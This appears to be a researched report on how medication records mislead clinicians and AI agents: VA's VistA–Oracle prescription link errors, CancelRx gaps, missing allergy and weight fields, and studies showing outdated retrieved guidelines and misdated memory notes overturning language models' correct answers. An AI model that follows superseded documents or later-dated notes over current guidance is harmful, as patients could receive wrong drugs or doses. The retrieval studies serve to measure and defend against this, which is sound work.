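VA's pharmacy leaders emailed managers across the department on the evening of 31 March, and its patient safety center followed with notices in April and June. They told VistA sites to replace the automatic check with a manual one whenever a patient had been to a site that used the new system. The clinician had to compile the patient's medication list and look up the new drug's interactions in a reference database.

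VA OIG found that VA's leaders had no process for confirming that clinicians had received the instructions or were doing the checks. VA replied that every site had acknowledged the June notice, which shows that the sites received it but not that their doctors acted on it. VA also offered a reminder that appears in VistA when a patient has been to a new-system site. The reminder is a better safeguard than an email because the doctor sees it while writing the order, but using it was voluntary and only some sites adopted it.

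The manual check is also difficult when a patient takes many medicines. A VA leader told the inspectors that veterans commonly take 10 to 20 or more. Software can compare all 190 possible pairs of 20 medicines at once, but someone first has to type in every name. Neil Evans, who headed the record program and also sees patients, however, told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that the viewer's medication list was accurate, and that many doctors would use the separate interaction checker anyway because it gives better information. He also confirmed that VA did not require them to use it.

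Patients could have helped if they had known about the problem. In June 2023 a VA review team recommended writing to them, and in August it circulated a draft letter. The draft mentioned "some issues" with how the systems communicate and included a request that patients bring their medicines to every appointment in the original containers. This was useful advice because the labels on the containers do not depend on the repository. But the letter did not explain the risk of harm, and the plan had no date and no one assigned to send the letter. In October a leader at one site told the inspectors that no one there had acted because the plan did not appear to be final. At the February 2024 hearing, VA's witnesses promised to notify the veterans.

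### Why testing missed the error

VA's test plan concentrated on whether data got from the new system to the repository. Nobody had verified the data as VistA's users would retrieve them, according to written testimony in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* (Case, 2024). A test of delivery alone passes any message that arrives in the right format, so it would miss a wrong drug identifier, which has the same format as the right one.

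The error also arose only when a mail-order pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together. A test with a single prescription would have missed it, even if someone had compared the drug in both systems. An adequate test would give a fictitious patient several mail-order prescriptions, retrieve them in VistA, compare them drug by drug, and then place an order that should trigger a warning.

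Mike Sicilia, an Oracle executive, told the hearing that testing of these links was "very manual" and that he did not know why it had missed the error. He cited a newer case as evidence of improvement. In the new system, doctors order drugs in one application and pharmacists dispense them from another, and the pharmacists' changes did not reach the doctors' application. If a pharmacist had no 20 mg lisinopril tablets and supplied two 10 mg tablets instead, the doctor's screen still showed one 20 mg tablet. Both versions give the right dose, but an agent that combined the strength from one with the number of tablets from the other would order 40 mg or 10 mg.

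VA had withdrawn its first attempt to synchronize the two applications in April 2023 because dosage instructions got lost. Before a second attempt in February 2024, tests showed that the software handled well over 95% of cases but failed with some inhalers and unusual insulin regimens, so VA held it back. This supports Sicilia's point about testing before release, but it doesn't show that anyone was testing the link to VistA in the same way.

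### The old data, and who fixed what

Oracle's April 2023 correction applied only to new messages, so the wrong identifiers remained in the repository. VA's pharmacy council asked Oracle to resend the data, then withdrew the request in November 2023 and let the affected prescriptions expire. Robert Silverman, the council's co-chair, told the hearing that no process existed for resending or correcting the data, and that building one would have taken about six months and diverted effort from other repairs. This was a fair argument by November, since most of the prescriptions would have expired before the work was finished, but it is a weaker defense of leaving the data uncorrected for the previous seven months.

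VA instead ran a script that marked old entries as inactive so safety checks would ignore them. The script acted only on entries more than 485 days old, so the last wrong identifier would stay in use until August 2024, four months after the prescriptions had expired. Marking an entry inactive stops false warnings but does not restore the correct drug to the safety checks.

Oracle gave a different account. Sicilia testified that the company had sent ten data files between May and November 2023 to correct the repository, and said he was "not sure that we broke anything", given how many systems were involved. Case replied that he knew of no fix for the continuing faults. In a written response dated two weeks after the hearing, VA said that data from before 7 April 2023 were still in the repository with the wrong identifiers. The ten files evidently did not correct those data, though they may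 have corrected something else.

Evans also testified that VA had found no case of harm from the interaction-check fault. This is consistent with the prednisone case, which involved a missing prescription rather than a failed interaction check, but it is weak evidence of safety. As of December 2023, a VA leader had told the inspectors of no comprehensive plan to review the care of patients who had used both kinds of site, so VA would have found few cases of harm.

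VA accepted all nine of the inspectors' recommendations, and VA OIG lists them all as closed and implemented. It closed the recommendation on notifying patients in November 2024 and the other eight between February and August 2025. Those eight included correcting the data, reviewing patients for harm and making VistA clinicians aware of the manual checks. The list gives dates but not the evidence behind each closure. VA had planned to deliver a redesigned link in February 2025, the same month the inspectors closed the recommendation on data. They could also have closed it because the bad entries had expired, so the closure alone does not show that the new link works.

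### More sites on the new system

VA stopped most deployments of its new electronic health record system in April 2023 and resumed them in 2026. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, November 2026 testimony from Congress's audit office, reports that 13 sites received the system that year. Six sites already had it and VA plans to add 26 in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026). The same article reports that VA had not fully implemented 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations. According to GAO, the 18 recommendations cover operational testing and other subjects.

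The link will matter more during the rollout than it did in 2023, when 5 of 171 medical centers had the new system. Two centers picked at random would then have used different systems about 6% of the time. That chance rises to about 20% with 19 centers on the new system and about 39% with 45. The true share of affected patients should be lower, because people mostly use sites near home and VA has been switching neighboring sites together. In June 2026, for example, it converted four centers in Ohio and Kentucky (Olsen 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky*).

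### What an agent can learn about the link

An agent that read the repository in 2022 could have found a recent entry with a valid drug number and every field filled in, and the entry could still have named the wrong drug. Checks on the data alone would have caught only some of VA's faults:

| Check | Wrong drug number | Drug stopped, but no message sent | New prescription missing |
|---|---|---|---|
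| Date of the entry | No | Only if the entry looks too old | No |
| Confirmation that messages arrived | No | No | Only if a message got lost on the way |
| Match between drug number and drug name | Yes, if the message includes the name | No | No |
| Comparison with the original record | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last check is the only one that works for all three faults, and at VA it meant opening the viewer. Doing this for every order takes time, so it helps if the agent can detect when the link may be unreliable. It would need a list of the other sites the patient has used, any reported faults in their data, and the date a test prescription last came through correctly. It would also need to check whether the other system was running when it made the request. MeriTalk quotes the inspectors' count of 360 outages, severe slowdowns and malfunctions at the first five sites. If the software returns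 an empty list during an outage, an agent could take it to mean that the patient has no prescriptions there.

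## Cancelled prescriptions that were still dispensed, and clinical fields left blank

Suppose a doctor at the clinic in the lisinopril example reads the cardiologist's letter on 24 March and marks the drug as stopped. The clinic's medication list is now correct. But the pharmacy keeps its own list in separate software, where the prescription the agent sent on 12 March is still active, perhaps with several refills. The pharmacy may message the patient that her tablets are ready, and she may think her doctor wants her to take them again.

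Adrienne Allen, a physician in Massachusetts, began to study this problem after one of her patients came back still taking a drug that Allen had stopped. In ACP Internist's *‘Discontinued’ medications a problem when using EHRs* (2013), she explained that doctors assume the pharmacy is told when they stop a drug, because their software sends new prescriptions there and often asks them for a reason when they stop one. The only organization she knew of whose pharmacies learned about stopped drugs was VA, which then still ran entirely on VistA.

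### How often pharmacies dispensed stopped drugs

Allen and Sequist examined a year of records from a group practice whose clinics and pharmacies used separate systems. They studied common long-term drugs, such as those for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Doctors had stopped 83,902 of these drugs for 30,406 patients, and the practice's pharmacies dispensed 1,218 of them (1.5%) at least once in the following 12 months. The Hospitalist's *Prescription refills may continue after discontinuation* gives rates of 1.4% for lisinopril and 2.5% for metoprolol, another heart and blood-pressure drug. Patients on 15 or more medicines were twice as likely to receive a stopped drug as patients on fewer.

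About half of the practice's prescriptions went to outside pharmacies, which the study did not cover. If the 83,902 stopped drugs include some that patients collected elsewhere, the true rate is higher.

The investigators read 416 charts and found signs of potential harm in 50 patients, or 12%. Eighteen had reactions such as low blood pressure or a slow heartbeat, 17 had abnormal laboratory results, eight were receiving duplicate drugs, and seven had a documented allergy to the drug. In five of those seven, the "allergy" was a cough, a common side effect of lisinopril and related drugs.

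Allen extrapolated the 12% to all the wrongly dispensed drugs, which probably overstates the harm. She described the chart review as selective, and *CancelRx* (Chui, Brown and colleagues, 2020) cites the study as finding that 34% of the drugs met the study's high-risk criteria. That matches 416 out of 1,218, so the investigators seem to have read the charts of the riskiest cases. If none of the other cases led to harm, the overall rate of harm would be about 4%.

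### How CancelRx works

CancelRx is an electronic message that cancels an electronic prescription at the pharmacy. When a doctor stops a drug, the clinic's software sends a CancelRx message with the prescription's order number through Surescripts, a network that connects US clinics and pharmacies. The pharmacy's software looks for the prescription with that number and blocks further sales.

If the software finds no match, a pharmacist can search the patient's profile and link the message to the right prescription. A pharmacist who can't find the prescription can click "No Match Found," which sends a refusal to the clinic. Some pharmacies cannot receive CancelRx messages. Messages to them fail, and the clinic's software creates a task for a medical assistant to contact the pharmacy.

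Chui and colleagues studied the change at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, which introduced CancelRx in October 2017. They counted a cancellation as successful if the pharmacy's software also showed it within 72 hours. The success rate was 34% in the year before and averaged 93% in the year after. The true earlier rate may have been somewhat higher, because the researchers often had no order number to match records between the two systems, but this is unlikely to explain such a large increase. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2022) found an immediate rise of 78 percentage points for opioids and other controlled drugs at the same health system.

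All 15 pharmacies in the Wisconsin study belonged to UW Health and handled only about a tenth of its prescriptions. Results with outside pharmacies could be worse.

About 7% of the cancellations still failed. Chui and colleagues suggest that some prescriptions were so old that the pharmacy had already deactivated them, which is harmless, and that others had moved to a different pharmacy, where the drug could still be dispensed. Notices of the failed cancellations went to an inbox folder at the clinic, and some of the medical assistants responsible for it did not know it existed.

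### Fewer wrong sales, and some wrong cancellations

The Wisconsin study measured whether the pharmacy's list was correct, not whether patients received the drug. *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation* (2023) measured sales at another health system's pharmacies. Before CancelRx, patients bought 8.0% of stopped prescriptions (2,162 of 27,171) within six months of the doctor stopping them. After CancelRx, they bought 1.4% (369 of 26,127). Allen and Sequist's starting rate was much lower, but they counted only certain long-term drugs and may have included some prescriptions that patients filled elsewhere.

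In Wisconsin, about two-thirds of stopped prescriptions stayed active on the pharmacy's list before CancelRx. The two health systems are not strictly comparable, but pharmacies' lists seem to have been wrong far more often than patients collected a stopped drug. An agent that reads the list will encounter all of these errors, including those that never led to a sale.

CancelRx can also stop a drug that the patient still needs. In a pilot described by Pitts, Yang and Woodroof (2022) in *The impact of electronic communication of medication discontinuation (CancelRx) on medication safety*, sales of stopped drugs fell to zero, but some cancellations were unintentional. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Good Intentions, Unintended Consequences* (2022), 10 of 49 drugs that doctors later reordered might have been cancelled by mistake. Wisconsin pharmacists described this happening when a patient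 leaves the hospital with two prescriptions, one for immediate use and one for the usual pharmacy, and someone cancels the wrong one. The pharmacists could not reverse a CancelRx cancellation.

The pharmacists also received many messages that made no difference, such as those about antibiotics the patient had already finished. At first most looked into each message. Nine months later many just dismissed them, which took five to ten seconds per message.

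### Stopped drugs that never trigger a message

CancelRx works only for prescriptions that the clinic sent electronically. In *Discontinuation of outpatient medications*, Pitts, Yang and colleagues (2022) examined all 63,485 outpatient drugs that one academic health system stopped in October 2018, and only 36% had been prescribed electronically. Another 41% were drugs that patients had reported or that staff had copied from other sources, and the rest were prescribed on paper or by other non-electronic means. If 86% of the electronic prescriptions produced a message, as in the 2023 sales study, pharmacies would receive notice of about 31% of all stopped drugs.

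This gap affects the lisinopril patient because the clinic had written the prescription, so the hospital had no order number to cancel when it stopped the drug.

Dose changes can also go wrong, and they were the main reason for stopping a prescription in Allen and Sequist's study. *Ambulatory Medication Change Workflows' Effect on Communication to Pharmacies* (2025) tested the buttons a doctor can use to change a dose in one record system. With default settings, "change" was the only single-step function that cancelled the old prescription at both the health system's own pharmacies and outside ones. "Reorder" and "adjust sig" (the sig is the dosing instruction) had different results for the two kinds of pharmacy, and "taking differently" sent nothing to either. A doctor who halves a dose with the wrong button may leave the old strength active at the pharmacy.

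Some doctors cancel a prescription by typing the instruction into the notes of a new one. For *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions* (2018), Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues searched 1.4 million new prescriptions for such instructions. An agent that reads only the coded drug and dose fields would miss them.

Use of CancelRx has grown quickly. Surescripts reported 3.8 million transactions for 2018 and 277.8 million requests for 2025. These figures don't show how many of the messages were matched to a prescription to cancel.

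Even a successful cancellation may leave out the reason. Doctors gave one for 59% of the drugs in the October 2018 data, and the Wisconsin pharmacists wished the messages included it. If lisinopril disappears from a pharmacy's list without a reason, an agent cannot tell whether the doctor stopped it because the patient's tongue swelled up or was just changing the dose, in which case a new lisinopril prescription may be fine.

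### Allergies that only one system contains

A cancellation message depends on someone recording the decision to cancel. Other errors begin when nobody enters a fact, or when someone enters it in a different system.

*Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* (Bakor and Ramírez, 2026) compared the drug-allergy records of 223 patients at La Paz University Hospital in Madrid with their records in the region's primary care system. The two systems do not synchronize automatically. Only the hospital system had an allergy entry for 94 patients, and only the primary care system had one for 36. Both systems had entries for 88 patients, but for 12 of them the two systems listed entirely different allergies. The remaining five patients' allergies appeared only in free-text notes.

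An agent connected only to the primary care system would therefore have found no allergy entry for 99 of the 223 patients, or 44%. The rate among all patients would be much lower, because the study included only people with a documented allergy. This selection also explains much of the paper's finding that the systems agreed less often than chance would predict, because it left out most of the patients for whom both systems would correctly have had no entry.

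Decision support software usually gives no alert when an allergy is missing from the record, as in the lisinopril example. The prescription checker in *OntoPharma* works the same way, because it searches the patient's allergy history for the prescribed drug. One Madrid patient's amoxicillin allergy was missing from the electronic record. No alert appeared, and the patient received amoxicillin and went into anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction.

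Checking the dose does not help here. Suppose a doctor orders 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day, a usual adult dose, for a patient whose penicillin allergy is recorded only in the other system. The software accepts the order because the daily total of 1,500 mg is below the maximum, even though this patient should not be given amoxicillin at all.

An entry of "no known allergies" can also mislead. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Coroner issues warning after fatal penicillin treatment* describes a patient who died after a severe penicillin reaction. Her electronic record showed no known drug allergies, and the coroner could not establish where related information had come from. Paramedics and a nurse also reported that she had denied having any allergies when asked, so asking her again might have brought the same answer.

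### What software does when the weight is blank

The study *Access to clinical data for direct oral anticoagulant prescriptions in community pharmacy* examined 583 first-time prescriptions for a group of blood thinners whose dose can depend on the patient's weight and kidney function. Body weight was missing from 74% of them and kidney function from 45%. The prescribing doctor may have known these values, but the pharmacist could not check the dose from the prescription alone.

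Edoxaban is one of these drugs. *Factors influencing the inappropriate dosing of rivaroxaban and edoxaban* gives the dosing criteria for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, based on European guidelines and the drugs' package inserts. The standard dose is 60 mg once a day, but patients who weigh 60 kg or less, such as a woman who weighs 54 kg, should get 30 mg.

Suppose the prescribing software has a rule that suggests 30 mg if the weight is 60 kg or less, and her weight field is blank. What happens next depends on how the programmer handled blanks:

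- In many database languages, comparing a blank with a number gives neither true nor false, so the rule does not fire. The software accepts 60 mg, twice the right dose, as if she had a normal weight.
- Some programs turn a blank into zero. Zero is less than 60, so this patient gets the right dose by luck, but an 85 kg man with a blank weight field gets half the dose he needs to prevent a stroke.
- The software can block the order until someone enters a weight. This avoids both errors but delays treatment. A hurried clinician may also enter a guess, which later users cannot tell from a measurement.

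A doctor or an agent may not know which of these the local software does. HSSIB, which investigates safety problems in England's health service, found no core national safety standards for designing or buying hospital prescribing systems. It warned that the systems' functions can therefore vary between hospitals.

Weight matters even more for children, because doctors calculate many of their doses per kilogram. In *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*, a study from Saudi Arabia, no weight was available for 112 of 545 children (21%). An old weight can also lead to the wrong dose. At 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, a child who has grown from 10 kg to 12 kg since the last weighing should get 180 mg, but the old weight gives 150 mg.

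### An old kidney test and an assumed weight

Doctors often estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work less well. The Cockcroft–Gault formula gives the creatinine clearance in milliliters per minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women.

For the blood thinner rivaroxaban, the criteria above give a standard dose of 20 mg a day, a reduced dose of 15 mg if the clearance is between 15 and 49, and no rivaroxaban below 15. Consider a 78-year-old woman who weighs 66 kg and whose creatinine is now 1.1. Two different record problems lead to the same overdose:

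| What the agent uses | Weight | Creatinine | Clearance | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, current values | 66 kg | 1.1 | 44 | 15 mg |
| An old creatinine result | 66 kg | 0.9 | 54 | 20 mg |
| An assumed weight, because the field is blank | 80 kg | 1.1 | 53 | 20 mg |

Every field in the second row contains a number that was once correct. OntoPharma's kidney check uses the most recent result if there are several, which is sensible, but that result can still be years old.

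Errors of this kind are common. *Direct-Acting Oral Anticoagulants and Potential Inconsistencies with FDA-Approved Dosing* examined 51,128 patients in nine US health systems and found that 3.0% had a higher dose than the drug's label supports and 6.8% a lower one. For rivaroxaban, 715 of 12,330 patients had too high a dose. Of those, 685 had a clearance below 60, which is 21% of the 3,209 rivaroxaban patients with clearance that low. The researchers could sort these patients by clearance, so missing data cannot be the whole explanation. Some doctors may not have looked at the value, or may have had a reason to depart from the label.

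Software sometimes replaces a missing kidney value with another measurement. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of alerts for sudden kidney injury in intensive care, used each patient's last creatinine result before admission as the baseline, or the first result from intensive care if there was no earlier result.

When a patient's normal creatinine is not on record, using the first intensive care result as the baseline can hide a kidney injury that began earlier. Suppose the patient's normal level is 0.9 and the first result is 1.8. Creatinine has doubled, which is a moderate kidney injury under the usual criteria, but the comparison shows no change because 1.8 is treated as the baseline.

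### How FHIR can record that a fact is missing

FHIR, the health-data standard, distinguishes "no known allergies" from "not asked". HL7's *Absent or Unknown Allergies* also has narrower codes for no known medication, food or environmental allergies, and a separate code for having no information about allergies.

| What the clinic knows | How FHIR can record it | What a search for allergy entries returns |
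|---|---|---|
| The patient has no known allergies | An allergy entry with the code "no known allergies" | That entry |
| Nobody has asked | An empty allergy list with the reason "not asked" | Nothing |
| No information is available | An allergy entry with the code "no information about allergies" | That entry |

An agent can easily miss the explanation in the second row, because it is attached to the list and a search for individual entries will not find it. In *No known allergy to specific drug and no evidence of disease* (2017), a discussion among FHIR developers, one participant quotes the specification's advice against using the list's empty reason to report "no known allergies". The advice was meant to let software find all allergy data in one place.

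A "no known allergies" entry can go out of date, but the sample entry in HL7's *Example AllergyIntolerance/nka (JSON)* includes the date it was recorded, so an agent can check how old it is.

FHIR has a field for recording why a measurement such as weight or creatinine is missing, with codes such as "not asked", "unknown" and "not performed". But to use it, someone has to create an entry for a measurement that nobody made, and a busy clinic has little reason to do this, so the agent will usually find no entry.

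Real records often leave these distinctions out. In *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan*, an audit of 88 patients on one ward, 79 had no documented allergy. Staff had written "none known" on the drug charts of 78 of them but in the clinical notes of only 19. An agent that read digital copies of the notes would find a blank for 60 patients whose status was on another sheet. The drug charts are not necessarily more reliable, since staff who write "none known" for almost everyone may do so without asking.

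### Sending notice of a change, or showing a gap

CancelRx and FHIR's codes address different failures. A notice like CancelRx helps when someone knows a fact has changed but other people's records do not yet show it. If the hospital had sent the clinic an electronic notice on 3 March, the clinic could have corrected its medication and allergy lists before the patient asked for more tablets. Marking gaps with FHIR's codes would not have exposed the outdated lisinopril entry, because that field was not empty.

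When a fact was never recorded, there is nothing to send in a notice, but a visible gap in the record can still help. If the clinic's allergy list had been marked "not asked", the agent would have had a reason to ask the patient about reactions before renewing the drug, and she could have told it about the swelling.

Someone also has to be able to find the missing information. In the study of blood-thinner prescriptions, pharmacists requested a missing weight in 101 cases and obtained it in 86, asking the patient about half the time. They requested kidney function in 171 cases and obtained it in 139, but asked the patient in only three. They usually checked a pharmacy, doctor's or laboratory system or contacted the prescriber. An agent that can only message patients could obtain many missing weights but very few missing kidney function results.

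Some missing fields do not affect the decision. A 45-year-old man with a current creatinine of 0.9 and no recorded weight would have a clearance of 73 even at 50 kg, and more if he were heavier. Based on his kidney function, the standard 20 mg of rivaroxaban is therefore the right dose at any likely weight. For the 78-year-old woman, the dose changes at about 75 kg, so the agent needs to find out her weight.

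## Outdated documents that overturn a model's correct answer

The failures so far involved facts that a language model could not have learned in training, such as one patient's allergy. Agents also retrieve general documents such as treatment guidelines, and the model has often already learned the current advice. An outdated document can then turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often this happens.

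### 317 reversals of guidance

The researchers collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. A typical medical reversal concerns beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. Doctors used to prescribe them routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but guideline writers have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice.

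Each case has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer, and two short documents in the same format, one supporting each answer. The researchers first asked a model the question without any document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with the outdated document in the prompt. The poisoning rate is

answers that were right without retrieval and became wrong with the outdated document ÷ all answers that were right without retrieval.

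OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without retrieval. After it received one outdated document per question, it got 74 of the 83 (89%) wrong. This rate excludes questions that the model got wrong without retrieval, because the document cannot have caused those errors. Unclear answers count as wrong.

GPT-5.5 did much better in the other fields. The outdated document overturned 12 of 46 answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small. The paper doesn't specify whether the prompt told GPT-5.5 to follow the document, an instruction that made a large difference in other models.

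### Neutral wording and an instruction to follow

Most of the experiments used two model families that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training sets.

The neutral prompt gave the document's year and recommendation, then asked the question. The stronger prompt added the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". On the medical questions, this instruction raised the poisoning rate from 37% to 75% in Qwen-7B and from 30% to 66% in Llama-8B. In each model, 19 more answers became wrong and none became right.

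Developers give models instructions like this to keep them from making things up, and it works when the document is current. But even with the neutral wording, outdated documents still overturned about a third of the correct answers. Labeling the document "most current" also raised Qwen-7B's rate of overturned answers, to 61%, when there was no instruction to follow the document. Search software that puts such a label on everything it returns could therefore lead models to abandon correct answers even without that instruction.

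Larger models were not reliably safer. Under the instruction, outdated medical documents overturned 58 of Llama-70B's 64 correct answers and 47 of Qwen-72B's 55. Across four models and four fields, the share of correct answers overturned ranged from 17% to 91% and was lowest in software.

Ahmed and colleagues also gave six models the up-to-date medical documents and again instructed the models to follow them. Four models then answered all 87 questions correctly, and the other two answered 86 correctly. The documents corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that had been wrong without retrieval. The models almost always followed current documents but also followed outdated ones most of the time, so they distinguished only weakly between the two.

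In a separate test, the researchers asked the two smaller models to label each medical document as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-8B labeled all 87 outdated documents superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen-7B labeled 76 of the outdated documents uncertain. Flagging outdated documents did little to prevent wrong answers. When instructed to follow the document, Llama-8B still gave a wrong or unclear answer to 35 of 53 questions that it had answered correctly without retrieval, although it had labeled every one of those documents superseded. The labels and the answers came from separate prompts, so the model did not see its own label when it answered. A later section covers the related problem of agents that notice a conflict and proceed anyway.

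### Dates alone, and a stated end of validity

Outdated and current documents differ in content as well as age, so the comparison above cannot show whether a model responds to age. For 50 reversals with a well-documented end date, the researchers therefore kept the document, question and answer options the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked.

Suppose a 2014 document recommends a drug, and the recommendation ended on 1 June 2020. The model gets the question once as if in 2018, when the old answer is right, and once as if in 2022, when it is wrong. The researchers measured the gap

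*G* = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after it has been superseded).

The score is 1 for a model that switches every time and 0 for one that ignores the date, whether it always follows the document or never does. In one version of the test, the prompt gave only the dates of the document and the question. In two others, it also gave the time when the recommendation stopped applying, either in a sentence or a small table.

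| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Qwen-72B made 6 of the 50 switches and Llama-70B made 7 when they had only dates. Qwen-72B made all 50 in both formats when the end of validity was stated, and Llama-70B made 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The smaller models also improved but remained unreliable.

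The large models may be able to read dates and still fail here, because the years 2014 and 2022 do not show that the recommendation ended in 2020. Plenty of advice lasts longer than eight years. With only those dates, the model has to recall when the guidance changed. Once the prompt states the end date, it only has to compare two dates. The model therefore needs *v*₂, the end of the validity interval, as well as the document's date.

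The clinic's lisinopril entry also had no end date. A large model would very probably have used one, but the clinic could not provide one until the hospital's letter arrived.

### What happened inside the models

The researchers also looked for where in the two large models the date affects the answer. A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers, each of which represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers. The researchers ran two prompts that differed only in the date of the question, one before the guidance ended and one after. Then they copied only the numbers for the question's date from the "before" run into the "after" run.

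After the swap, the model favored the old answer, as though the question had come before the guidance changed. In Llama-70B, the swap multiplied the odds of the old answer over the other by about 2,500 (a shift of 7.82 on a natural-log scale). The shift was even larger in Qwen-72B. Copying the numbers for the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, changed almost nothing.

The researchers made the swap in the first layer, where the numbers for a date contain little besides the date itself. This was close to retyping the date, so the result is not very surprising. The later layers are more informative. About halfway through Llama-70B, and later in Qwen-72B, the date's influence reached the position where the model produces its answer. Attention heads, which move information from one part of the prompt to another, accounted for much of the early transfer.

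The same heads were also active when the models compared two ordinary dates or checked whether a number exceeded a threshold. One group of heads in Llama-70B accounted for 39% of the effect in the validity task, 36% in the date comparison and 35% in the threshold task. The models seem to use a general ability to compare two values, and the experiment provides no evidence of a separate mechanism for detecting outdated advice. This fits the table above, where the large models did well only when they had both values. But the researchers used at most 20 cases per model, all ones in which the model already switched correctly, so the results provide little evidence about why models fail.

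### How far the results carry over to real retrieval

The test documents were about a line long. A real guideline has pages of context, which might mention a newer edition or make the old advice more convincing. Earlier research suggests that the quality of the text matters a good deal. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares one study in which models kept their own answer 47% of the time with another in which they followed the document 96% of the time, and attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The poisoning rates are therefore evidence that the failure is common, but weaker evidence of how often it will occur in a particular product.

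The models in the main tests also received one document at a time, whereas a search usually returns several. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied outdated and current passages together. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and built 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They tested models on a sample of 10,000. A model scored 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer.

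Llama-70B scored 88.7 out of 100 when it received the current passage and two irrelevant ones on similar subjects. Adding one outdated passage reduced the score to 66.2 and raised wrong answers from 4% to 15%. Llama-8B fell from 84.5 to 49.1 and Qwen-7B from 73.1 to 33.8. The prompts included the current date, the date of each document's last change, and an instruction to prioritize the newest information. The models did worse when a search found only outdated passages than when it found nothing useful, because they gave confident wrong answers instead of saying they did not know.

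An obsolete statement can lower accuracy even when it doesn't give the model more to read. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) replaced an unrelated statement with an obsolete one while keeping the amount of text the same. Both of the Qwen models tested did worse, and whenever an answer went from right to wrong, the model had chosen the obsolete value.

The order of the passages also matters, but developers can't easily exploit this because the better order depends on the model. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama-70B scored 83.9 when the newer one came first and 61.0 when it came last, while Qwen-7B scored 7.8 with the newer one first and 61.5 with it last. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models tended to favor earlier evidence, which fits Llama-70B but not Qwen-7B.

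The outdated passages in Ouyang and colleagues' test came from earlier versions of the same article, so they were nearly identical to the current ones. Real outdated documents vary more, and some will be easier to recognize as outdated.

### A later date can mislead

When two items conflict, their dates can strongly affect which one a model follows, and sometimes lead it to the wrong one. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models tasks such as booking a meeting room. An authoritative calendar entry gave Room B, while an outdated note in the agent's memory gave Room A. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed the note when it was plainly a note. When the researchers made the note look newer than the calendar entry, the model followed it in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the version.

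The effect jumped when the note was dated just one day later than the calendar entry, rather than growing gradually with the difference in dates. The larger models could read the dates correctly when asked. They were applying a sensible rule, to trust the later entry, but the later date did not mean that the information was more current. The late-scanned hospital summary in the lisinopril example could mislead an agent in the same way. Putting the outdated note back under a heading that identified it as a note removed this jump.

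This result is compatible with that of the 50-reversal test, although the two tests used different models. A model can use dates to choose between two conflicting items, but the date on a single document gives it no reason to think that the advice no longer applies.

### Contradictory studies of medicines

Retrieved medical documents can conflict even when none has been formally replaced. In *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked five models six standard patient questions about each of 1,476 medicines regulated in Australia, including how to use it and what side effects it has. The models answered from summaries of research papers published between 1975 and 2025. The researchers selected these summaries in three ways: those that best matched the question, those that contradicted one another most, and those that contradicted one another least. They compared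 the answers with the official patient leaflets.

The paper reports that word overlap with the leaflets fell by an average of 18.2% when the models received the most contradictory summaries instead of the best-matching ones, but its results table shows a drop of about 12%. Most of that drop seems to come from the poorer match to the question, because overlap also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory summaries. Contradiction might explain the remaining difference of 3% to 4% between the most and least contradictory sets.

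Word overlap is also a poor measure of medical accuracy, because an answer that says to take a tablet twice a day shares nearly all its words with a leaflet that says once a day. The study shows that contradictory evidence is common in medical searches, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the contradictions do.

### Accepting current advice and rejecting old advice

A model can get current advice right and still approve outdated advice when someone proposes it. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested for this with the DriftMedQA benchmark. For each of 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes care, they wrote an incompatible "outdated" version, for example by changing a diagnostic threshold or replacing one drug class with another. A model then turned each current and outdated version into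 11 patient scenarios, for a total of 4,290.

OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated ones. Its overall score, the average of the two, was 65%. A program that approved everything would score 50%, so the 90% figure alone greatly overstates GPT-4o's performance. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the outdated recommendations.

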